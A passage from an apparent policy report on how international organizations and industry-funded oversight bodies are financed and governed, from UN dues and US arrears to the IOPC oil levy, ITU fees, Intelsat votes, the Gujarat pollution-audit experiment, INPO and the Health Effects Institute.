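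The UN Charter gives each member an equal vote, and changing the Charter would have required ratification by two-thirds of the members. In December 1986 the Assembly instead kept equal votes and agreed by resolution that members should seek consensus on the budget, beginning with its overall size. A large payer could then hold up a budget even if it would have been outvoted.

The United States kept its vote and all its formal rights while it owed dues to the United Nations, and it was slow to clear the debt. At the end of 1990 it still owed $296 million, nearly three-quarters of all unpaid regular dues, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Regular Budget Contributions* (2013).

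The debt reached $414 million at the end of 1995. By then Congress wanted a smaller share of the bill as well as control over spending. In the Helms-Biden law of 1999, Congress offered to pay off much of the debt in stages if the UN met a list of conditions. The best-known conditions capped the American share at 22 percent of the regular budget and 25 percent of peacekeeping costs.

The Assembly agreed to cut the US share to 22 percent, starting in 2001. The cut was permanent and increased the percentages of 91 other countries. To help win agreement, American negotiators softened the change for the first year. The US government paid an extra 3 percent that year, about $31 million, and the UN credited the money to those countries. The money came from a foundation belonging to Ted Turner, an American media owner.

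The peacekeeping condition was never fully met. American officials told the Senate that the US share would gradually fall to 25 percent, and the United States began paying its arrears, but the share was still 27.89 percent in 2019. Schaefer concludes that the United States should have withheld the money until the lower rate took effect, and recommends doing so next time.

The UN probably had another reason for agreeing to a ceiling on American contributions to the regular budget but not to peacekeeping. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay for poorer countries' peacekeeping discounts. If the American share above 25 percent had gone to the other four, China, France, Russia and Britain, their peacekeeping bills in 2019 would have risen by almost 10 percent. The cost of the American reduction on the regular budget was spread over many more countries.

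The United States lost some goodwill by withholding payment. In 1996 it lost its seat on the committee that advises the Assembly on budgets, for the first time since the UN's founding, and diplomats attributed this partly to the debt. It later won the seat back.

### Leaving UNESCO and the WHO

American laws from the 1990s forbid the government to fund any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, voted on Palestine's admission in 2011, its members knew that the agency would lose 22 percent of its compulsory contributions if they approved it. They admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14.

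The threat was credible because the payments would stop automatically. But that also meant American diplomats couldn't bargain by offering to keep paying in exchange for a delay or a lesser status. The United States stopped paying, and in 2013 it lost its vote in UNESCO. It left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 with a promise to pay its arrears, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

The departures of 2025 and 2026 were much larger. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and it left in January 2026. *US may lose its voting right in United Nations* reports that Trump also announced withdrawals that month from about 66 organizations, 31 of them UN bodies.

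In his order on the WHO, Trump complained about the agency's response to COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of its members and an American bill far larger than China's. He set no terms on which the United States would stay. The WHO's other members made no visible concession on these points before the United States left. They raised compulsory contributions and reduced the budget, and the WHO cut a quarter of its staff, according to Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026).

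These cuts show how much the WHO needed American money, but they don't show that the United States got what it wanted. By leaving, it lost its vote in the World Health Assembly, its part in negotiating rules for the next pandemic, and the bargaining power that came from being able to leave. It can still offer to return, which might be very valuable to the WHO, but the remaining members have already made the painful cuts that such an offer would have helped them avoid.

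### The UN cash shortage

The United States paid nothing toward the UN's regular budget in 2025, and the year ended with record arrears of about $1.6 billion. By April 30, 2026, unpaid regular dues had reached $2.8 billion and unpaid peacekeeping dues $3.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the regular budget's cash to run out by the end of August, and the UN can't borrow commercially. It had already eliminated more than 3,000 posts, according to The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026).

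A 75-year-old financial rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to return unspent money to its members as a credit against future dues. The rule counted money as unspent even if the UN had never received it.

Suppose one member owes $22 million of a $100 million UN budget and pays nothing. The other members pay their $78 million, and the UN spends it all. The accounts still show $22 million of the budget as unspent, so the UN credits that sum to all members according to their shares, with $17.16 million going to the members that paid and $4.84 million to the debtor. The members that paid deduct their credits from what they owe for the next $100 million budget and pay only $60.84 million. If the debtor again pays nothing, the UN has 22 percent less to spend than the year before, although no other member has broken any rule.

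Members discussed the rule in March 2026 and put off a decision. On June 30 they agreed by consensus to change it for a four-year trial. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN returns an unspent balance only if it received the cash. In the example, it would return nothing and collect $78 million again in the second year. If it had received $78 million and spent $75 million, it would return $3 million. If a member is in arrears, the UN puts that member's share of a credit toward its debt.

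The change first applied to the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. Ramanathan had expected to return $1.5 billion within a year but now expected to return about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

This reduces the harm a debtor can do, because its missing payment no longer lowers what other members pay in later years. But it adds no penalty for not paying. Ramanathan told Xinhua that the only real solution was for every member to pay in full (*UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026).

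A US official said in August that any payments would depend on continued reform of the UN. The UN had cut its regular budget for 2026 by about 7 percent and its new peacekeeping budget by 10 percent, and had moved more than 2,000 jobs from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession, because the UN had run out of cash and would have had to cut spending anyway. The Assembly also approved a regular budget about $200 million higher than the one Guterres had proposed, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025).

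The Assembly's decision mattered less than usual, because the UN can't spend money it doesn't have. By withholding payment, the United States could reduce actual spending without persuading anyone to vote for a smaller budget, but it couldn't choose what the UN would cut. China tried to do that through the budget negotiations. With Russia's support, it sought to remove many human rights posts from peacekeeping missions, but Human Rights Watch reports that European and other delegations saved most of the posts.

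The American payment in September came a week before the Assembly opened and was large enough to protect the country's vote. This suggests that Article 19 influences a large debtor as it nears the limit, although the administration gave no reason for paying. The rule seems to have produced only enough money to keep the vote, since $1.3 billion remained unpaid.

### When a threat to leave succeeds

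A member with a large share of the bill has an obvious advantage. If it pays a fraction s of the budget and leaves, the others must raise their own payments by this proportion to keep spending unchanged:

increase = s ÷ (1 − s)

If a member that pays 25 percent of the budget leaves, the remaining members' bills rise by a third, compared with 0.1 percent if the departing member paid 0.1 percent. The other members would therefore offer little to keep such a small contributor.

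The formula also shows why the Assembly accepted the ceiling of 22 percent. Cutting the American share from 25 percent raised the others' share from 75 to 78 percent, so their payments rose by 4 percent. Their payments would have risen by 33 percent if the United States had paid nothing, and accepting the ceiling would also recover some of the old debt. A large payer is therefore most likely to succeed when its demand is modest. The other members refused to accept votes in proportion to payment, which would have required them to give up far more.

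A member's threat to withdraw its money is weaker if somebody else is willing to pay. In May 2025 China promised the WHO $500 million over five years. This was much less than the United States had been giving, so the WHO still had to shrink, but even a partial replacement makes it easier for the remaining members to refuse a demand. It also gives the new payer more influence, which the departing country may not like.

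For a threat to leave to work, the other members must also believe that the country can manage without the institution. The United States has its own disease-control agency and can give health aid directly to the countries it chooses, so its threat to leave the WHO was easy to believe. Liberia pays about 14.5 percent of the IMO's budget but could hardly make the same threat, because its shipping register depends on rules that ports around the world accept, and shipowners could move to another flag. A government that wants inspectors inside a rival's nuclear plants would also find it hard to threaten to leave the IAEA, because the rival would never admit that government's own inspectors.

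Even with all these advantages, a government has to ask for something the other members can deliver, and be ready to accept it. The United States did this over the 22 percent ceiling. At UNESCO its own law prevented a compromise, and at the WHO it announced its departure without stating any conditions for staying.

Founders can weaken such threats by making it slow or expensive to leave. WAICO requires at least a year's notice, and a departing member still owes its unpaid contributions. Under ITER's stricter treaty, no member could give notice during the first ten years, Europe can't leave at all because it is the host, and any other member that leaves must still provide its full share of the construction costs.

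These clauses give the remaining members a legal claim but no practical way to collect from a government that refuses to pay. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country first met its financial obligations for that year. The United States later gave notice and left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025.

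## State-run bodies in which companies pay or vote

Some bodies run mainly by governments take money from private payers, who sometimes get a say in return. They do this because companies have money and technical knowledge that governments lack, and because courts can usually force a company to pay a bill but cannot force a government to pay its UN dues.

### A levy on oil

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) in London pay for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is missing or too small. The main fund, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, and a Supplementary Fund offers extra cover to 34 of them. These two funds and a predecessor have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

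The money comes from whoever receives the oil. Any company or public body that takes in more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year, in a member state, has to contribute. Oil counts each time it comes ashore after a sea voyage, even if it came from another port in the same country. Each year the member states decide how much to raise, and the Funds work out a rate:

rate per tonne = total levy ÷ tonnes received in all member states

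In November 2025 they set a levy of £8 million for administration and smaller claims. Contributors had received 1,445,223,684 tonnes of oil in 2024, so the rate was £0.0055355 per tonne, or just over half a penny. Large spills have separate levies, based on the oil received in the year before the spill. The table shows what a company that received 10 million tonnes in each relevant year would pay at the rates in IOPC Funds (2025).

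| Purpose of levy | Total (£ million) | Year of oil receipts | Rate per tonne (£) | Company's bill (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration and smaller claims | 8.0 | 2024 | 0.0055355 | 55,355 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, Singapore, 2024 | 15.0 | 2023 | 0.0104126 | 104,126 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, Netherlands, 2018 | 6.5 | 2017 | 0.0042006 | 42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, Philippines, 2023 | 5.0 | 2022 | 0.0034586 | 34,586 |
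| All four | 34.5 | | | 236,073 |

The company owes about 2.4 pence per tonne, on a product that sells for hundreds of pounds per tonne. It can't avoid the levy for a spill by closing its terminal afterwards, because the bill is based on the year before the spill. Any money left after all the claims are settled goes back to the contributors. For the *Erika*, which sank off France in 1999, they paid £118 million and later got back £51.2 million.

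Under this formula, the main payers differ from those at the UN. Indian companies and public bodies received 17 percent of the oil in 2024, followed by those of Japan and South Korea with 10 percent each. India pays only about 1 percent of the UN's regular budget. The UN's two largest payers contribute little or nothing, because the United States isn't a member and China takes part only for Hong Kong.

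The Supplementary Fund once had a ceiling like the UN's. In 2006 Japan received 31.64 percent of the oil, but the treaty limited its share of contributions to 20 percent, which raised the rate for everyone else by 17 percent. Under the treaty, the ceiling lapsed once the oil received by all members passed a billion tonnes, and it has not applied since 2010. The UN's ceiling has no set end point, so the Assembly would have to vote to remove it.

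### Votes for states and none for contributors

Each state has one vote in the 1992 Fund's Assembly, which sets the levies. Contributors have no vote, though some industry associations attend as observers. In 2024, 38 member states received no contributing oil, so their delegates could vote for a higher levy without anyone at home paying more. However, the treaties cap the compensation they can approve for each spill.

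Countries that receive a lot of oil get some protection on the 15-member Executive Committee, which decides on claims. Under IOPC Funds' *Resolutions of the 1992 Fund* (2024), the Assembly must choose seven members from the 11 states with the largest oil receipts, and the other four can't compete for the remaining seats. On the 2024 figures, those 11 states received 75 percent of the oil but can hold only 47 percent of the seats.

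Governments hold these seats, and they don't always want what their oil companies want. A government with a busy oil port also has a coast to protect, and it may need to claim compensation itself. An oil company that wanted lower compensation would have to persuade its own government, which would then need the support of other governments.

### Collecting when a state fails to report

The Funds bill companies directly, but they rely on governments to identify the companies and report how much oil each one received. Thirty member states had reports missing at the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic, which joined 26 years ago, and Syria, which joined 16 years ago, have never sent one, according to IOPC Funds (2025).

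Since 2008 the 1992 Fund has put pressure on such governments by deferring payment of their own claims. The current rules, which date from 2016, apply when a state is two or more years behind with its reports, or has a contributor two or more years behind with its payments. The Fund still assesses claims from that state's public authorities, but doesn't pay them until the overdue reports or payments are dealt with. Fishermen, hotels and other private victims still get their money. States in breach of their duties can also lose the right to sit on the Executive Committee. In February 2026 the Fund was deferring payment for 15 states, and 36 couldn't be elected to the committee, according to IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026).

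The penalty matters only if a state has a spill, so a government that expects none can easily ignore it. Russia is one of the 15, because of unpaid contributions, and two tankers, *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, spilled oil there in 2024. If Russian authorities have valid claims, they will not receive any money until the arrears are paid.

In 2023 the Assembly therefore allowed the Funds' Director to estimate how much oil a company had received and bill it accordingly, for past years as well if necessary. If the Director estimated that an unreported refinery had received 2 million tonnes in 2024, its bill for administration and smaller claims would be £11,071. In 2025 the Director concentrated on six states with long gaps in their reports, gave each an estimate and invited corrections. A company could still refuse to pay, and the Fund would then probably need help from the courts of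 a country that had already failed to cooperate. The Assembly anticipated legal challenges in its resolution.

The missing reports probably cost the other contributors little. In October 2025 the Funds expected 17 of the 31 governments and territories with incomplete reports to declare no oil. Reported oil receipts for 2024 were 1,425 million tonnes, and the total used for the levy, which included estimates, was about 20 million tonnes higher. If the Funds had not billed for those 20 million tonnes, the rate for everyone else would have risen by about 1.4 percent.

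The Funds report that contributors have paid 98 percent of their contributions. That is a better record than the UN's, but it doesn't prove that companies are more reliable than governments, because the sums are tiny for an oil company and member states have a duty to make sure that their companies pay. Sometimes a company can't pay. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that sanctions have blocked Iran's contributions and that the Funds have waived the interest since 2023.

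A state can also take on the debt itself. South Africa's government pays the Fund and then recovers the money through a national levy on oil receivers, as SARS's *International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund* (2026) explains. The Fund therefore has only one payer to collect from in South Africa, but it again faces the risk that a government might not pay.

Governments are now copying the model for chemicals, liquefied gas and other dangerous cargoes. Companies that receive these cargoes will pay after an accident, and states will run the fund. The treaty setting up the fund dates from 1996 but enters into force only on November 29, 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026). It needed 12 states to join, and some of them had to report at least 40 million tonnes of cargo between them, so the levy on companies still depends on governments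 being willing to report this cargo.

### Companies as paying members of the ITU

Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets telecommunications standards. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups.

States and companies both choose how many units to pay, but their units have different prices. ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) sets these annual rates:

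| Member | Price in Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| State, one unit | 318,000 |
| State in the lowest class, one-sixteenth of a unit | 19,875 |
| Company, one unit | 63,600 |
| Company, minimum for radio or for standards work | 31,800 |
| Associate, limited to one study group | 10,600 |
| University from a developed country | 3,975 |

The lowest classes are open only to the least developed countries and others with special permission. A company's unit costs one-fifth of a state's, so when governments hold down their own unit price, they also limit what companies pay per unit. Governments have not raised their unit price since 2006, and ITU (2025) proposed keeping it at 318,000 francs for 2028 to 2031. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports that the member states approved the financial plan for those years in November 2026.

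ITU member states choose how many units to pay for, which favors some large economies. In 2024 China paid for 20 units and the United States for 35, so China paid 57 percent as much, whereas the UN charges it 91 percent as much. To prevent sudden losses, the ITU asks any state that wants to pay less to cut its units by no more than 15 percent at each conference, held every four years.

The ITU expects 129.9 million francs from membership fees in 2026, of which companies, universities and other non-state members provide about 16.7 million, or 13 percent. It expects another 14.5 million francs from fees for satellite filings, through which governments register the frequencies and orbits their operators plan to use. Some satellite companies may therefore contribute more to the ITU through filing fees than through membership fees.

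Membership gives companies a place in the study groups, where engineers draft standards. A full company member can send experts to all the study groups in the sector it has joined, propose new work and submit draft text. An Associate can take part in only one group. Company members can also comment while purely technical standards are being approved. When a standard affects regulation, as with telephone numbering, only states can approve it.

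Only states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body. In November 2026 they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes (Business News This Week, *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General*, 2026). They also elected the 48 states on the Council, which governs the ITU between conferences, and the 12 members of the board that rules on disputes about radio frequencies (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026). A least developed country that pays 19,875 francs can vote in these elections, but a company that pays 63,600 francs can't. Governments do, however, often include company employees in their delegations.

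In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese members proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. Membership allowed Huawei to put the idea on the agenda and have governments around the world debate it. But Western governments and many other companies objected, and the ITU did not take it up. Huawei would have needed more allies to succeed. Paying for more units would not have helped, since extra units bring no extra rights in a study group.

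The ITU fee is probably a small part of what an active company spends on taking part. The minimum of 31,800 francs would pay an experienced engineer for only a few months, and standards can take years of meetings. Companies that can afford to send several specialists to every meeting have an advantage that doesn't appear in the ITU's accounts, as do governments that lend staff to a secretariat.

### Intelsat's votes for users

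Intelsat gave companies votes. It began in 1964 as an organization of mostly Western countries that owned and ran communications satellites together. The United States could have built such a system alone, but Forethought says it gave up some control for the public-relations benefit of an international body.

Each government could name a telecommunications operator to invest and vote on its behalf. Most chose their state telephone service. The United States chose Comsat, a private company that Congress created in 1962. Its early shareholders included the telephone company AT&T. Comsat also managed the satellites.

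Each country's voting power was based on its investment share, which at first reflected its telephone traffic. When new members joined, existing members' shares shrank by the same proportion, but newcomers could take no more than 17 percent in total. According to Forethought, the American share could fall no lower than 50.5 percent, which implies that it started at about 61 percent (50.5 ÷ 0.83 = 60.8).

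Comsat always had a majority, but if members could not agree unanimously on an important matter, such as the budget or a major contract, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Australia, Canada and Japan together held only 8.5 percent at the start, so some of that support had to come from Europe. After 60 days, the requirement for several of these decisions dropped to 8.5 percent. The Europeans could therefore delay a satellite launch for two months but could not stop it if those three countries sided with Comsat.

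Permanent agreements replaced these rules in 1973 and tied shares to use of Intelsat's satellites. An operator with 6 percent of the use had to provide about 6 percent of the capital and had 6 percent of the votes. The agreements also limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of the board's governors. With 40 percent, Comsat could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed allies to stop a decision from passing with the support of all but three governors.

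Because shares were based on use, power shifted without a dispute over each change. Other countries' traffic grew faster than America's, and by the late 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth. At the IMF, by contrast, China has had to wait for members to agree to a change that would take votes from some of them.

Intelsat's problems began when undersea fiber-optic cables and private satellite companies started competing for its customers. With well over 100 member governments, it was slow to respond. Its rivals complained that treaty privileges, such as immunity from lawsuits, gave it an unfair advantage. They also objected that many of its owners controlled access to their home markets and had no reason to let a competitor in.

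In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatized by a deadline. The deadline and the importance of the market probably hastened the change, but members were already planning to privatize because of competition. In July 2001 they transferred the satellites to a private company, and the operators that had invested in Intelsat became the new company's shareholders. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer countries.

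### Private seats at the Global Fund and Gavi

Two health funds, the Global Fund and Gavi, give private organizations seats alongside governments. The Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi buys vaccines for poorer countries. Both are Swiss foundations rather than treaty organizations, so their founders did not have to restrict votes to states.

The Global Fund's board has 20 voting seats in two groups of ten. One group has eight seats for donor governments, one for private foundations and one for companies. The other has seven for developing countries and three for civil society and people affected by the diseases the Fund covers. If the board can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of each group. When everyone is present, that means seven of the ten votes, so four members of either group can block a proposal. The foundations and the companies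 would need two donor governments to join them to block one.

Governments have given the Global Fund more than nine-tenths of its money. Private donors hold a tenth of all the votes and a fifth of those in the donors' group, so their share of the votes is at least as large as their share of the funding. But the company seat represents business in general, and a company can help choose who fills it without being a large donor.

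On Gavi's board, developing countries and donor governments have five seats each, and researchers, civil society and vaccine makers are also represented. The Gates Foundation, WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank have permanent seats. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't.

The Gates Foundation has influenced Gavi since its pledge of $750 million in 1999 helped create the organization. Without that money, Gavi might not have existed or would have started much smaller. The foundation's single vote on a board of more than 20 members explains little of this influence, which comes mainly from the size of its grants and from other donors' knowledge that it could reduce them.

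It is harder to show that vaccine makers gain from their seat on Gavi's board. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion through Gavi to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccine to poor countries. Pfizer and GSK received most of the money, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the price was too high. The board seat may have helped the companies, but so few firms could make the vaccine that they would have had a strong bargaining position without it. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know what the donors were ready to offer before the industry's representatives gave their views.

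These seats also create a conflict of interest that oil companies don't have at the IOPC Funds. A vaccine maker can sell to Gavi, and a group that Gavi finances can sit on its board. Both organizations have rules that members should stay out of decisions affecting their own interests. These rules work better for particular contracts than for general strategy, where a decision to buy more of one type of vaccine could benefit a whole industry.

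### Private pledges for CERN's next collider

In December 2025 CERN announced that private donors had pledged €860 million toward the Future Circular Collider, a proposed accelerator in a tunnel about 91 kilometers long. The donors were the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN had never received private support on this scale for a major accelerator.

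The pledges are worth roughly 800 million Swiss francs. That is more than three times what Germany, CERN's largest contributor, pays in a year, but about 5 percent of the estimated 15 billion francs that the collider's first stage would cost. Member states would have to provide most of the rest, largely through CERN's normal budget.

The main known condition is that the donors pledged the money for this collider, so CERN can't count on it for anything else if the members decide not to build. The pledges carry no voting rights under CERN's existing rules. Only member states vote in the Council, and the financial tests in its Finance Committee count only their contributions. A private agreement could still cover matters such as the timing of payments or public recognition.

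The Council has not yet approved construction, and CERN has been working toward a decision around 2028. The pledges could affect that decision by making the project look more affordable and by letting its supporters argue that CERN may lose €860 million if members choose a different machine. Germany's research ministry publicly questioned in 2024 whether the project was affordable. If Germany changed its mind, that would be weak evidence of donor influence, because the pledges cover 5 percent of the cost and such projects often exceed their budgets by more than that. It would be stronger evidence if members chose this collider over a cheaper one they had preferred before the pledges.

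### Why the private payers pay

A useful test of a payer's motive is what it would lose by stopping.

| Arrangement | What a private payer loses by stopping | Main reason for paying | Formal say |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOPC Funds | A lawsuit or national penalties may follow | It must | None |
| ITU membership | Its place in the study groups | It wants a say | Takes part in drafting standards, but has no vote at the main conference |
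| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | Its share of the satellite system | It uses the service | Votes in line with use, with a cap for the United States |
| Global Fund and Gavi | Its standing as a donor | It supports the work and may want a say | Seats on the board |
| CERN's proposed collider | The chance to help build it | It supports the work | None |

The ITU is the clearest case of companies paying for influence. Most of its telecommunications standards are free to download, so a company doesn't need to join just to follow them. Its satellite filing fees are different because they are charged for a service that operators need, international recognition of their frequencies.

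None of the motives in the table applies to the vaccine makers on Gavi's board, since they don't have to pay to be represented. Gavi wants them there because it needs their products and manufacturing knowledge. A company can therefore get a say by offering something other than money.

In these cases, compulsory payment does not bring formal influence. The oil companies must pay but have no votes, while private donors to the Global Fund have seats even though they can stop giving at any time. This makes sense because an organization has to offer voluntary payers a reason to stay. The ITU would find it difficult to triple its company fees without offering more in return, because many companies could take their standards work to industry groups instead. An oil company can avoid the levy only if it stops receiving oil by sea in a member state or persuades its government to leave the treaty. If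 the government left, the whole country would lose its cover against spills.

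## Safety and standards bodies financed by the industry they serve

Some companies pay the people who inspect their plants, write the standards they must meet or study the harm their products cause. Unlike the oil companies that finance the compensation funds, these companies are paying for judgments about themselves, and they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

Payment can influence an inspector even without a bribe. If a company can choose its inspector and change to another next year, inspectors who are easy to please will get more work. Credit ratings may have the same problem, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. A study by Strobl and Xia compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. But companies that bring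 an agency a lot of business may be unusual in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether payment caused the difference. An experiment could show whether payment has such an effect, and researchers in India ran one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

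Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they assigned about half at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

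- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

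The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old system, to compare the auditors' reports with what was in the air and water.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the checks | 19% | 14% |

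"Just under" here means 75 to 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the checks showed that 59 percent exceeded it.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their customer, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors.

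Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system in a survey about six months after the last audits, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The reductions probably depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the experiment, the board had ordered utilities cut off at about one plant in ten, and it reserved the harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

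The study can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits, and checks would have less effect if plants could still hire the most lenient firm. They found some evidence, outside the randomized comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped by itself.

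The result is limited evidence about bodies financed by an industry, for two reasons. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so they never tested a pool that the plants paid into and could threaten to cut. Also, a second team can check whether a dust reading is right, but two competent teams could disagree about whether an AI model is safe, which makes it harder to pay an evaluator for accuracy.

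### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its members pay for it and their executives sit on its board, yet it has a reputation for being hard on them. INPO supplements the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the two prepare some official documents together, such as the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

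INPO's board approves the dues each year, and a member's share depends on how many plant sites and reactors it has, not on how well it runs them. Insurance partly corrects for this. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, expects its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a utility money even though INPO cannot fine it.

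INPO bases its ratings on peer review. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watching the work and questioning staff. The team reports to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant. Chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private meeting of their peers, and hearing this in front of peers can be more uncomfortable than getting a letter from a regulator.

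INPO keeps its reports from the public, although NRC staff can read them. The argument for secrecy is that workers will admit mistakes more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But outsiders then have to infer from the plants' record whether INPO is lenient. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor around 1980 to fewer than one, but NRC rules, better equipment and mergers among operators also contributed. Both INPO and the NRC failed to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel.

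Members accept criticism from a body they pay for mainly because the actions of any one utility affect all the others, as NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains. Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry. Under federal law, if the damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's own insurance, every operator in the country can also owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors. Each utility therefore has good reason to want the others inspected strictly, and it can't easily ask for gentler treatment for itself.

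The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has more influence over plants because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close them. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little result. After the shutdown, when the plant was losing money every day, INPO's president took its complaints about senior management to the utility's board of directors, and the top executives soon left.

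*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several startups planning new reactors are reluctant to join INPO. TerraPower has joined, the first advanced reactor company to do so (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). A startup with no reactor running gets little from peer review yet, and it may not feel that its future depends on how older utilities run their plants. The utilities would still suffer if a startup had an accident, but they can't make it join.

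### Research paid for by government and carmakers

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies how air pollution affects health. Leaders of the car industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) founded it in 1980, when they were fighting over the evidence for vehicle emission rules and neither trusted studies the other had paid for. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its usual funding as "balanced" between the EPA and the worldwide motor vehicle industry.

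Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can suggest questions and comment on plans, but they don't choose the scientists or approve the findings. A research committee of outside scientists selects and supervises the studies. A separate review committee, which had no part in selecting the studies, assesses the results, and HEI publishes them whichever side they support.

The best-known test of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) came in the 1990s, when industry critics attacked two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air with earlier death, and demanded the data. HEI gave the original data to a new team, which confirmed the main results in 2000. These results supported stricter rules, even though carmakers paid half of HEI's core budget.

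That is good evidence that industry money didn't dictate the result, but the EPA paid the other half and had used the original studies to justify its rules. Balanced funding works because the two sponsors want different answers, and each would notice if the other gained an advantage. It would give much less protection if a government wanted the same answer as its companies, as it might if it saw them as national champions competing with a rival.

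The balance also depends on both sponsors continuing to pay. HEI spent $1.90 million of EPA research money in the year to June 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806*. Another EPA award, listed by HigherGov, supports part of HEI's research plan for 2025 to 2030. The audit covers only federal money, so it doesn't show whether the carmakers gave a similar amount. If one sponsor gave $1.9 million and the other $5 million, the second would provide 72 percent of the joint budget, and HEI would find it harder to present itself as equally independent of both.

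### From donations to a compulsory fee in accounting

Investors depend on two private American bodies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules for company accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit them. Both now receive a levy that companies must pay, but until 2002 accounting standards and audit oversight depended largely on voluntary funding from the industry. FASB relied on donations from companies and accounting firms and on sales of its publications, and auditors paid for the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw them.

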